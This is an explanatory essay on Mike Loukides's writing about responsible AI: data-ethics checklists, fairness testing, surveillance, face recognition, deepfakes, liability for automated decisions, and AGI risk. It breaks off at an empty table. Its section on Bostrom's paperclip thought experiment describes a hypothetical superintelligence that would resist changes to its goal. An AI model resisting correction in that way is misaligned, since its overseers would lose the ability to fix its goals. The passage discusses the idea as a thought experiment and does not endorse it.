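# Mike Loukides on responsible AI, accountability and the harms of deployed systems

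## Mike Loukides and the case for checklists over oaths

Mike Loukides writes about technology for O'Reilly Media, which publishes computing books and runs an online training service. VentureBeat's undated author page, *Mike Loukides, O'Reilly Media*, lists him as Vice President of Emerging Tech Content and lists his books as including the manuals *System Performance Tuning* and, with co-authors, *Unix Power Tools*. His essays on ethics are short and read somewhat like manuals, dealing mostly with what a working programmer should do.

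Many of the essays appear on Radar, O'Reilly's blog, whose readers mostly build software or manage people who do. In one week of September 2026, Radar published pieces on API standards and on building an AI agent in half an hour, along with others on AI safety and national control of AI. Loukides usually uses "we" to mean people who build software.

The essays are about deployed systems, meaning software already in use on real people rather than research or hypothetical models. Such a system is biased if it systematically tends to treat some groups of people worse than others. It has disparate error rates if it is wrong more often for one group than for another. Model drift is the decline in a model's accuracy or fairness after release, as the world becomes less like its training data. Redress is a way for a person harmed by a decision to have the decision reviewed and reversed and the harm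 repaired. Accountability is the duty of identifiable people or companies to explain a system's results and bear the consequences.

Between 2016 and 2018, a series of events led data scientists to argue about professional ethics. Bots and false news stories spread during elections, and courts adopted risk scores for bail and sentencing. O'Reilly's *The five Cs* (2018), which Loukides wrote with two co-authors, discusses Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a quiz to gather Facebook data on players and their friends. It also covers Strava, a fitness company that exposed American bases and patrol routes in Iraq and Afghanistan by releasing its users' exercise data. In February 2018, the Data for Good Exchange conference produced a draft code of principles for data science. DJ Patil, the Obama White House's former chief data scientist, called the event the field's "Constitutional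 Convention". Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect that May.

### Four objections and thirteen questions

By July Patil had joined Loukides and the data scientist Hilary Mason in doubting that an oath would do much good. Their essay "Of Oaths and Checklists", which O'Reilly published that month, makes four objections. A person takes an oath once, if at all, and has no reason to think about it on an ordinary working day. Its principles are too broad to act on: for centuries doctors who meant to do no harm did a great deal of it because they did not believe they had to wash their hands. People who have endorsed an oath may also conclude that they cannot be behaving badly. Finally, an oath does not explain how to carry out its principles. It is much harder to obtain informed consent from people at the scale of the internet than to declare that researchers must obtain it.

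Their alternative comes from the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) deals with mistakes that experts make even though they know better. Everyone in an operating theatre knows not to leave a sponge inside the patient, but under stress people leave one anyway. A box that someone has to tick at every operation turns the principle into a step of the work. Loukides, Mason and Patil want a short checklist of this kind for software. They credit the UK government's Data Ethics Workbook with making people think, but it has 46 open-ended questions for developers, which they call "an effective way to ensure that ethical thought doesn't happen."

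Their own list has 13 questions. The essay prints them in a single run; the grouping below follows what each one guards against.

| Danger | What the team asks itself |
|---|---|
| Attack, abuse and theft of data | Have we listed how people could attack or abuse this? Do we have a plan to secure user data? |
| Bias and unequal errors | Is the training data fair and representative? Do we understand the possible sources of bias in it? Does the team have varied backgrounds and opinions? Have we tested for fairness across user groups? Have we tested for disparate error rates? |
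| Use of data without real consent | What consent do we need? Do we have a way to collect it? Have we explained what users are agreeing to? |
| Harm after release | Do we offer redress? Can we shut the system down? Do we monitor for drift? |

A team goes through the list at the start of a project, so that nothing on it comes as a surprise later, and again before every release. The authors favour questions of the form "have we done this?" because they are hard to evade. Not all 13 questions have that form. "What consent do we need?" can't be answered yes or no, and a team can never fully understand the sources of bias in its data. The questions about a shutdown mechanism or a channel for redress come closest to Gawande's sponge, because a team can check whether each exists.

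In the same month the three authors published a 39-page book, *Ethics and Data Science* (2018), which adds the "five Cs", five headings for discussing a design. Consent means agreement about what data a company collects and how it will use that data. Clarity means that people can understand what they agree to. Consistency means keeping to the agreement over time, control is the user's power to change or withdraw data later, and consequences are the harms that a team should try to foresee. The authors say that many "unknown unknowns" stay unknown because nobody wanted to know. They suggest that teams also consider a checklist before release.

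### What a truthful tick takes

The question about disparate error rates looks like one of the simplest on the list. Suppose a bank has a model that approves or rejects loan applications, and tests it on 1,200 past borrowers whose repayment records it knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Repaid the loan | 800 | 120 |
| Repaid, but the model rejects them | 80 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
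| Defaulted | 200 | 80 |
| Defaulted, but the model approves them | 60 (30%) | 4 (5%) |
| All errors | 140 (14%) | 28 (14%) |

The model misclassifies 14% of each group, so a team that compares only those totals will honestly check off the item. But the model rejects 20% of reliable borrowers in group B and 10% in group A. The totals match only because it also approves a far larger share of group A's defaulters. The bank therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it tests anything, and the one that harms applicants is wrongful rejection.

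It also needs enough people. The 20% figure comes from 120 borrowers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 27%, entirely above group A's 8% to 12%. With only 30 such borrowers and 6 rejections, the interval would be about 6% to 34%, and the bank could not tell whether the model treated the groups differently.

Suppose the engineers adjust the model until both groups have the same error rates, 10% for wrongful rejections and 30% for wrongful approvals. Of the 780 people it approves in group A, 60 default, or about 8%. Of the 132 it approves in group B, 24 default, or about 18%. The default rates differ because 80% of group A repaid overall, compared with 60% of group B. As long as repayment differs between the groups and the model approves some people who default, equal error rates will produce unequal default rates among the people approved. Someone at the bank has to choose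 which rates to equalize, and the checklist doesn't help with that choice.

The data covers only the 1,200 people who received loans, so the bank doesn't know how the applicants it refused would have behaved. The bank also can't run the test unless it knows which group each person belongs to. The draft principles of February 2018 recommended removing data on race, gender, disability and religion where possible, as a cure for bias. A bank that followed that advice could not have found the gap.

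Read literally, the question is only about whether the team has tested. A bank that found the gap and shipped the model anyway could truthfully tick the box. For the tick to mean equal error rates, the bank would have to write down which error it measured and what gap it would tolerate, then repeat the test after release to catch drift. This is hard, and practitioners interviewed for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) asked for guidance and resources from their organisations for this kind of group-by-group evaluation.

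### What an oath can do

Virginia Eubanks, who had interviewed families subject to automated welfare systems for her book *Automating Inequality*, published an "Oath of Digital Non-Harm" in 2018 in response to the February conference. It is better than the oaths Loukides and his co-authors had in mind, because several of its clauses are specific enough to break. Those who swear it promise not to keep data just because they can, and to put informed consent ahead of convenient design when the two conflict. Another clause rules out any system that would overturn an established legal right of the poor.

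That last promise is a refusal to build. The 13 questions don't cover refusal because they are written for a product that is going to be released. A system for cutting people off from benefits could have representative training data, equal error rates and a working off switch, and pass every item on the checklist.

Eubanks also argues that the people whom these systems judge most harshly should have a voice in the field's ethics. Six of the 13 questions on the checklist refer to users or their data, but a defendant with a risk score is not a user, and none of the questions requires the team to speak to that defendant. *The five Cs* partly fixes this by calling for discussion with "those who might be harmed" as well as with users. However, the first objection that Loukides and his co-authors raise still applies to Eubanks's oath, because nothing in it prompts anyone to return to it on the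 day of a release. An oath seems better for deciding whether to build something, and a checklist for remembering what to do once that decision is made.

### Checklists in hospitals

The case for checklists relies on evidence from surgery. Loukides, Mason and Patil write that Gawande found checklists could eliminate basic mistakes "almost completely". In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the list was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%, which is a large improvement but far from elimination. The study counted complications of every kind, so it does not show how often surgeons still made basic mistakes, such as leaving a sponge in a patient.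 It also had no control group, so the hospitals may have improved for other reasons.

The gain nearly disappeared when a whole province adopted checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The study does not prove that checklists do nothing, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise, and three months is a short time for surgical teams to change their habits.

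Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario result, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* gives one explanation for it: hospitals that reported perfect use of the list had probably not achieved it. This bears directly on software, because a ticked box is weak evidence that anyone did the work. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also has mixed results. In one American study it covers, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths did not change.

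### Checklists in AI teams

Researchers studying AI checklists soon took up the 2018 essay. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They agree with Loukides and his co-authors that principles, even sworn ones, do not settle daily decisions. But they criticise the yes-or-no items common in such lists for making a contested judgment look like simple compliance. They prefer the model of the structural engineer's checklist, which is meant to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

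The practitioners saw a use for checklists that the 2018 essay does not mention. Fairness work in their companies depended on individuals who kept raising the subject and suffered socially for it; one described being the "annoying squeaky wheel". An official list would let such a person ask the question because it was next on the form. Several wanted the equivalent of a "big red button" that anyone could press without being seen as a troublemaker. They also expected colleagues to game any item with a number in it. Most of them would have failed the question about drift, because their teams typically tracked revenue, speed and adoption after release, but not fairness.

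*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, practitioners had rarely built fairness checklists into their work. By 2024, some data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to suit their products, much as the 2018 essay invited readers to do. Practitioners' understanding has lagged behind. The review describes some who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify the model, and others who tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so there is little evidence comparable to the hospital research and no good estimate of how much harm an AI checklist prevents.

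One detailed study of completed forms comes from academic research, where a careless answer matters less than it would in a product. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the forms for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language technology. They count 53% of authors in the main track as dismissing the potential risks of their work. Where authors answered "no" to an item and were supposed to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Answers contradicted one another in 281 of the 1,809 main-track forms, or about 15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%. A short answer can still be a good one, and some of these papers may carry no risk worth discussing.

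Even so, the result weakens the best defence in the 2018 essay. Loukides, Mason and Patil concede that a team can tick a box after poor work, but reply that it has "at least gone on record". The record makes people accountable because a false tick can later be held against them. But Jinnath and Zhao believe that the EMNLP authors knew their answers would become public, and many still filled in the form carelessly. People are held to account only if somebody reads the record and acts on it. Otherwise, a completed checklist provides the same cover that Loukides, Mason and Patil objected to in oaths.

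Checklists still have a more modest use. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), trainers give practitioners a checklist only to help them decide where to begin, and expect them to add their own questions. The evidence supports this limited use. A checklist can get a busy team to raise a subject it would otherwise have skipped, but how well the team then deals with it depends on its skill and on what its managers reward.

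### Answering for code that AI writes

Loukides's 2026 essays address a newer version of the same problem, which is that AI now produces more code than people can read. In O'Reilly's *Beyond Code Review* (March 2026), Loukides abandons the idea that a human should inspect every line. Machine-written code takes so long to understand that reviewing it soon uses up the time the machine saved, and hardly anyone reads the assembly code a compiler produces. He argues that people should instead apply their judgment to the specification, which records what the customer needs, and to verifying that the finished system meets it. Developers are then accountable for choosing the right problem and checking the result.

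Other developers were not persuaded. A day before Loukides's essay appeared, Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, endorsed the view that review exists mainly to decide whether a piece of code belongs in the product. Loukides would settle that in the specification, but the specification is written before the code, and only someone looking at the code can notice anything in it that nobody asked for. When Jonathan Corbet posted the essay's verdict on code review to a forum of Linux developers, one commenter accepted the plan on the condition that AI first learn to translate specifications reliably and reproducibly. The comparison with compilers is weak on this point, because engineers can reproduce a compiler's output.

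The essay doesn't discuss bias or redress, but its method has consequences for both because verification checks only what the specification includes. If the hypothetical bank's specification left out error rates by group, its loan model could pass every test and still make more errors for some groups than for others.

Two months later, in O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* (May 2026), Loukides turned to the developers who are supposed to do the checking. The essay uses Margaret Storey's term "cognitive debt" for the state in which developers have working software whose structure they no longer understand. Tired developers fall into it fastest, because they accept whatever runs and passes the tests. Loukides writes that AI agents cannot yet keep track of a large project's overall structure over the long term, and that doing so is "our job." Developers also have to guide the agents when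 they repair bad code. A developer who no longer understands the structure can do neither, and could not explain to an injured customer why the system did what it did.

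## Who answers for automated decisions: bias, surveillance and false content

Well before AI wrote much code, Loukides was writing about software that makes decisions nobody looks at. *Automating ethics* (O'Reilly, March 2019) starts with systems that approve loans, trade stocks, select news and recommend jail sentences. These systems make what would count as ethical choices if a person made them. A company that bases those choices on data alone has also taken an ethical position. No staff could handle them all, since one arises every time data passes from one site or purpose to another. Loukides concludes that engineers have to build ethics into the systems. He calls this position "problematic and troubling" but sees no alternative.

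He also insists that only people are ethical actors, and that nobody escapes responsibility by blaming the machine. These claims can both be true only if people can be responsible for decisions they did not make one by one. Perhaps nobody at a bank has read a particular loan application, but somebody chose the model, set the cut-off for rejection and decided whether applicants could appeal.

### What a spam filter gets right

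Loukides's example of a responsible system is Gmail's spam filter. Google's servers compare each incoming message with patterns across the huge volume of mail they receive. If the message looks like spam, the filter moves it to the recipient's spam folder without asking. If the filter can't tell, it delivers the message, possibly with a warning. Recipients have 30 days to retrieve misfiled messages, and marking a message "not spam" helps correct the model. Loukides counts spam filtering as ethical decision-making because it affects what people can say and to whom. Few users object, partly because email would be unusable without the filter.

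He draws his design rules from this example. A system should stay out of the user's way, because asking permission for every message would be worse than the cookie notices on websites. It should pass doubtful cases to a person, and its decisions should be reversible. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies data ethics, told Loukides that having a way to correct bad decisions matters more than getting every decision right. He adds that this redress must be open to everyone and involve a human, even though humans are often unfair themselves.

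The rules are harder to follow outside email. If an email filter marks 1% of a million messages as uncertain, it can leave those 10,000 small decisions to its users, who make them for free. A lender whose model marked 1% of a million applications as uncertain would have to pay staff to review 10,000 files, so it has a reason to set the model to mark fewer. Decisions are also unusually easy to reverse in Gmail, because the message stays intact in a folder that the recipient can open. The sender can't open that folder and usually doesn't learn that the message was misfiled, and a rejected borrower is in much the same position.

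The essay uses credit card fraud detection as its example of failure. A card company once cancelled Loukides's card after someone charged a motel room in Oklahoma to it, and he was glad not to pay for the room. Years later, a company repeatedly rejected his card at a restaurant where he often ate, and could neither fix the transactions nor prevent more rejections. Spam filters also make mistakes, but users can overrule them.

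Giving users more power to correct a system can also do harm. Loukides points out that estate agents could "correct" a housing model until it recommended homes by race or religion. Gmail's button both retrieves a message from spam and influences how the filter treats later ones. A housing site or a lender would need to separate those functions, so that someone could reverse one decision without teaching the model their prejudices. Loukides does not work out how to do this, and admits that he has dealt with only the simplest cases.

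Five years later, he returned to redress in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI*, written with Laura Baldwin, O'Reilly's president (Baldwin and Loukides, 2024). They ask whether a human could still approve a loan that an AI system had wrongly denied. They think the output of transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, is nearly impossible to explain, and suggest that companies may do best to avoid such models wherever they owe people an explanation, which includes almost anything involving money. This advice goes further than the 2019 rules. A Gmail user can read a message and see at once that it isn't spam, but a loan officer who doesn't know why the model denied the loan has to assess the application from the beginning. Baldwin and Loukides concede that checking an AI's work may be as hard as doing it.

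### When data changes context

Redress helps less with surveillance, because nobody can take back a disclosure once an insurer or an employer has acted on it. Loukides therefore looks at where data goes. He relies on Helen Nissenbaum, a Cornell Tech professor who wrote *Privacy in Context* and argues that trouble comes when data moves from one context to another. Loukides is happy for a hospital to send medical images to a study that trains radiologists, but he objects if it sends them to an insurance consortium, which could use them as evidence of a "pre-existing condition", or to a marketer who could send him fake diagnoses.

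Loukides also cites the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to decide which advertising circulars to send and so revealed a customer's pregnancy to her parents. He argues that privacy technology could not have protected her, because the problem was how the company intended to use the data. He imagines labeling data sets and models with their permitted uses, so that software could block improper transfers. By his account, nobody had begun this work in 2019, and he expected people to attack and game any such scheme. Labels might not have helped Target's customer, because the company inferred her pregnancy from ordinary purchases, and a label that allowed it to use those purchases for its own advertising would have permitted the circular.

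The context of data can also change even if the data stays in the same place. In *Changing contexts and intents*, Tim O'Reilly and Loukides (2019) discuss a million photographs that IBM took from Flickr to train face recognition systems. IBM did not ask the photographers or the people in the pictures. Anyone who wanted a photograph removed had to supply its original address, so they had to know already that IBM was using it. Many of these people had posted their pictures when automated face recognition was close to science fiction. Since then, all public photographs had become potential training data, even those that nobody had copied yet.

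O'Reilly and Loukides ask whether a new use of data serves the purpose for which the person shared it. They don't require new consent for every new use, because that approach has produced sweeping agreements that people accept unread. A Google Maps user shares a location to get from place to place, so Google may pass it to Uber to guide a driver there. Targeting advertisements is a different purpose, and a phone company that resells customers' locations has clearly betrayed their trust. The test works for these examples, but Google also gains from the arrangement with Uber, and the company holding the data is usually the first to judge whose interests a new use serves. O'Reilly and Loukides want users to have a way to tell a company it has gone too far, but they don't describe one.

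### Bias in data and in institutions

IBM collected the photographs to make face recognition less biased, but doing so created another harm. Loukides distrusts remedies that deal only with data. In O'Reilly's *Pause AI?* (2023), he rejects the idea of removing bias from training data, because the system would then base its decisions on data that doesn't reflect any reality. He would keep the biased data, train the model to decide fairly in spite of it, and audit the results.

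An earlier essay, *Power, Harms, and Data* (Loukides, 2020), suggests why the record is worth keeping. It considers data showing that Black and white Americans mostly live in separate neighbourhoods. This could be because people prefer to live that way, or because lending, education and property policies kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods for many years. The data alone don't show which explanation is right, but a developer who removed the data would also remove evidence of what the policies did.

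This argument is weaker when the trouble is a gap in the data. If a face recognition system fails on Black women because its training data includes too few of them, adding more photographs, taken with consent, is a reasonable fix. Loukides allows for this when he discusses PULSE, a program that turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. He writes that better training data could presumably reduce such errors, but someone still chose the data and released the program. He thinks a team that included Black developers would have been more likely to catch the problem. He also notes that people pixelate faces to protect identities, so a more accurate PULSE could do more damage.

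In *The circle of fairness* (O'Reilly, 2019), Loukides argues for auditing algorithms and asks for software that is "less unfair" and that developers keep improving. Judges and bank officers may not know their own prejudices, but an auditor can examine an algorithm's training data and test its results. He cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found it no more accurate than randomly chosen people, and they matched its accuracy with a model that used only age and number of prior convictions, while COMPAS uses 137 features. The comparison shows that the more complicated system has no advantage in accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether either model is fair.

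Loukides acknowledges that definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible, as the bank's loan model illustrated. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that AI policy documents give little guidance on choosing between such definitions, and the complaint applies to Loukides too. He wants systems to include appeal and redress because perfect fairness is out of reach. Appeals help people who know that a system has wronged them, but an applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell that the bank wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another.

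By 2020 Loukides no longer thought small improvements could make every system acceptable. A payday lender's model might set interest rates that meet some mathematical standard of fairness, but he thinks the industry exists to exploit poor customers, so no algorithm could make it fair. He says teams must also consider which applications not to build, a question missing from the 2018 checklist.

### Wrongful arrests and the 90% figure

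Face recognition is one of the applications Loukides doubts. In *Pause AI?* he writes that when police jail someone because of a mistaken match, there should be a quick process for finding the error, releasing the person and correcting the criminal record. Those responsible for the model should pay penalties too large to treat as a business cost. Human witnesses also misidentify people, but companies sell face recognition to the police for profit. If proper accountability made some products uneconomic, he would accept that nobody should develop them.

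The essay expresses horror at reports, then five years old, of police systems with "false positive rates over 90%". In statistics, a false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system flags, so a rate of 90% would mean flagging nearly everyone who walked past the camera. The reports almost certainly gave the share of alerts that were wrong instead. South Wales Police, for example, scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff and received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297, or 93%, were false.

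A fairly accurate system can produce a figure like that when very few people in the crowd are wanted. The table assumes that cameras scan 100,000 faces and detect 90% of the wanted people.

| Wanted people in the crowd | Share of other people flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 53% |
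| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | about 99 | 10% |

In the top row, the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, yet more than nine alerts in ten are false. The bottom row shows the same software in a crowd with more wanted people. Both percentages matter, because an officer needs the share of false alerts to judge how far to trust an alert, and passers-by need the false positive rate to judge how likely the system is to flag them wrongly.

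Facial recognition on live cameras has improved a great deal, although Loukides took "little comfort" in the possibility that the technology had improved. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with about 2,000 alerts, of which ten (about 0.5%) were false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is reason to keep checking for disparate error rates, although ten cases are too few to measure them well.

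Police also use face recognition to search for suspects after a crime, and this has led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams at home on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched a still from a shop's video to his driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to bar arrests based on a match alone. Redress took more than four years and came from the city rather than the company that supplied the software.

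### Cheap fakes

The person who causes harm with false content is often hard to find. In *A world of DeepFakes* (2019), Lorica and Loukides describe faking as one use of a technology that also has good uses. Software that can fake a politician's speech can also give people with the nerve disease ALS a synthetic version of their own voice, or create brain scans for training diagnostic systems without exposing patients' data. They therefore focus on the people who make harmful fakes and the platforms that spread them.

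Lorica and Loukides think that social media companies have the money and expertise to detect fakes, and that mass-produced ones will be fairly easy to catch, as spam is, because popular tools leave recognisable traces. But the companies earn more by showing fake media than by blocking it. Detection also has to be fast, because a fake does its damage almost at once and a later correction may even help it spread. They therefore propose that platforms test every video before showing it, even if this delays posting, though they doubt that Facebook would agree. These tests would be more obtrusive than a spam filter because showing a fake video, unlike misfiling an email, can't easily be undone.

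In 2019 they also agreed with The Grugq, a pseudonymous security expert, that cheap fakes were more useful than sophisticated ones for shaping public opinion. In *DeepCheapFakes*, Loukides (2021) asks what happens when AI makes sophisticated fakes cheap. His example is the 22 million public comments that the US communications regulator received in 2017 on its plan to end net neutrality. Internet providers funded a campaign that produced nearly 8.5 million fake comments for $8.2 million, or almost a dollar each, and a teenager generated another 7.7 million.

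Loukides estimates what the providers' comments would have cost with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. A customer could generate 10 million tokens, or pieces of words, for $400 a month. Assuming about four characters per token and five per word, that is 8 million words at $0.00005 each. At 20 words per comment, 8.5 million comments would cost about $8,500, roughly a thousandth of the original bill. The estimate covers only the writing. Many of the fake comments carried the names of real people who had not consented, and a campaign would still have to obtain names and submit the comments.

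Later experience supports the emphasis on cost. A writer at The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, reread a 2019 article on deepfakes and found that it had missed AI's main effect, which was to make fakes cheap and easy to produce. Lorica and Loukides's 2019 advice on spotting fakes is less useful now. They suggested looking for unnatural blinking, though they noted that newer software could already imitate natural blinking. Farid agreed on Science Friday that fakes had become basically indistinguishable from real media, citing his laboratory's perception studies. Lorica and Loukides also advised confirming a suspicious voice message by calling back on a known number, which remains sound because it doesn't depend on noticing flaws.

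Farid also doubts that filtering can solve the problem. In an interview with Scientific American, he argues for new liability rules and for action against the choke points that make deception cheap and profitable. Lorica and Loukides were warier of the law. They wanted sellers of political advertising to be partly accountable and to keep records of who paid for what, but feared that regulators would misunderstand the technology or listen too closely to the companies.

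### When many people share responsibility

Loukides's principle that humans are responsible doesn't identify which humans. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may buy it and have employees who act on its output. Each can blame another, and perhaps none could have prevented the harm alone, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

A court can often assign responsibility without tracing everyone's contribution. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page linked from that answer gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund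 within a week, but Air Canada refused. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Because the airline was selling Moffatt a service, it had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It had failed to do so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had not told him who built the chatbot or how it worked, and he did not need to know either to decide the case.

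The decision is limited as a precedent. Steve Hedley, a legal scholar, called it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), though he expected many similar cases. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI. The ruling also depended on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Finally, Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, whereas Williams had no such relationship with the company whose software led police to him.

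An American case has tested whether a supplier can be liable to people who are not its customers. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applications, and Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued Workday itself for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge held that a supplier could be liable under employment law for work that employers had delegated to it, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

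## Present harms and future catastrophe

Air Canada's customer lost money, and Workday's applicant may have lost a chance at a job. Some researchers worry about existential risk, the much larger danger of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or from even more capable AI. Loukides argues in reply, in three short essays, that present harms should come first.

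All three essays mention a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to leave room for people, though it doesn't hate them. It would also resist any attempt to change the goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

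Bostrom concludes that programmers must get the goal right before such a system becomes powerful. In the same paper, he still recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, partly because it could help people survive other dangers.

### Companies as paper clip maximizers

Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, finds Bostrom's thought experiment useful, "though not for the reasons Bostrom thinks." He borrows his argument from Tim O'Reilly, the publisher's founder, and the novelist Charlie Stross. O'Reilly believes that automated systems already run the economy beyond anyone's control and maximize short-term financial gain. He worries less about failures like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading software caused a sudden market collapse, than about the days when the software works properly and raises shareholder value at the expense of everything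 else. Stross similarly argues that corporations push up their stock prices regardless of the harm to people or the environment. Loukides concludes that paper clip maximizers already exist, and that they may make the planet uninhabitable long before anyone can build Bostrom's.

He returned to the idea in *Strawberry Fields Forever* (O'Reilly, November 2023). In Elon Musk's version of the thought experiment, an AI that picks strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. This reminded Loukides of a friend from his student days at Stanford, whose father had grown strawberries in what became Silicon Valley. The father lost the farm when the US government sent him to an internment camp for Japanese people during the Second World War. A real estate investor ended up with the land, which became a parking lot, and the father eventually killed himself. Loukides writes that our fears of AI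 "are really fears of ourselves".

The story doesn't quite fit the theory. An investor may have wanted the parking lot for profit, but the farmer lost his land because a government imprisoned him for his ancestry. Changing what companies maximize would not have saved the farm. Loukides asks instead for better people than Musk, and he fears that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also falls short. He doesn't explain how to find better people or put them in charge.

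The comparison is most useful for explaining how success can do harm. A factory that meets every production target can still poison a river and harm the people downstream. The comparison also applies to the companies that build AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

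Bostrom had ruled out this comparison in 2003, writing that corporations are not superintelligences, because they aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect and do many things worse than a single person. The difference matters for safety because a company that wants to do something terrible depends on customers, banks and employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. Bostrom's machine would need none of them and could copy itself very easily. Companies do resist control, for example by lobbying, but governments have often forced them to change. Experience with companies therefore helps explain why someone might release a dangerous AI, but it is a poor guide to stopping it afterwards.

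### How far off is AGI?

In 2019 Loukides wrote that we "may never have" AGI, and he repeated the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew how to build AGI and precautions designed for it might have been useless, while courts were already using biased risk scores. In 2023 he still wrote of "some unspecified long-term future".

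Forecasters now discuss much shorter periods. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical, but he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

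Capabilities have also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3%. That is still less than half, and the index covers only one kind of work. In his review of the year's evidence on AGI, Rob Wiblin found that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. The experiments he describes include a real café and a shop with AI managers.

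Even 2040 is only 14 years away, so Ng's comparison no longer works. The shorter forecasts also weaken Loukides's claim that we "won't get the chance to worry about AGI" unless we first solve today's problems. He was thinking partly of climate change, which is doing serious damage but is very unlikely to stop companies from building AGI by 2030 or even 2040. If these forecasts are roughly right, AGI will arrive while most of the problems on Loukides's list remain unsolved.

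### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

Loukides complains that Bostrom's paper clip example "diverts attention from the problems we're facing now". He thinks people enjoy discussing a hypothetical AI because it is less threatening than dealing with the economy or the climate. He also points out that Musk helped to popularize the fear of paper clip machines while building his own maximizers for batteries and space flights.

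Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Except for a control group, which read nothing, participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, these described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as a source of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial. In the first experiment, the researchers then asked participants what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. In the third, run in June, they asked all three questions.

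The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The last column comes from the June experiment. "Not significant" means the change could easily be due to chance, after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
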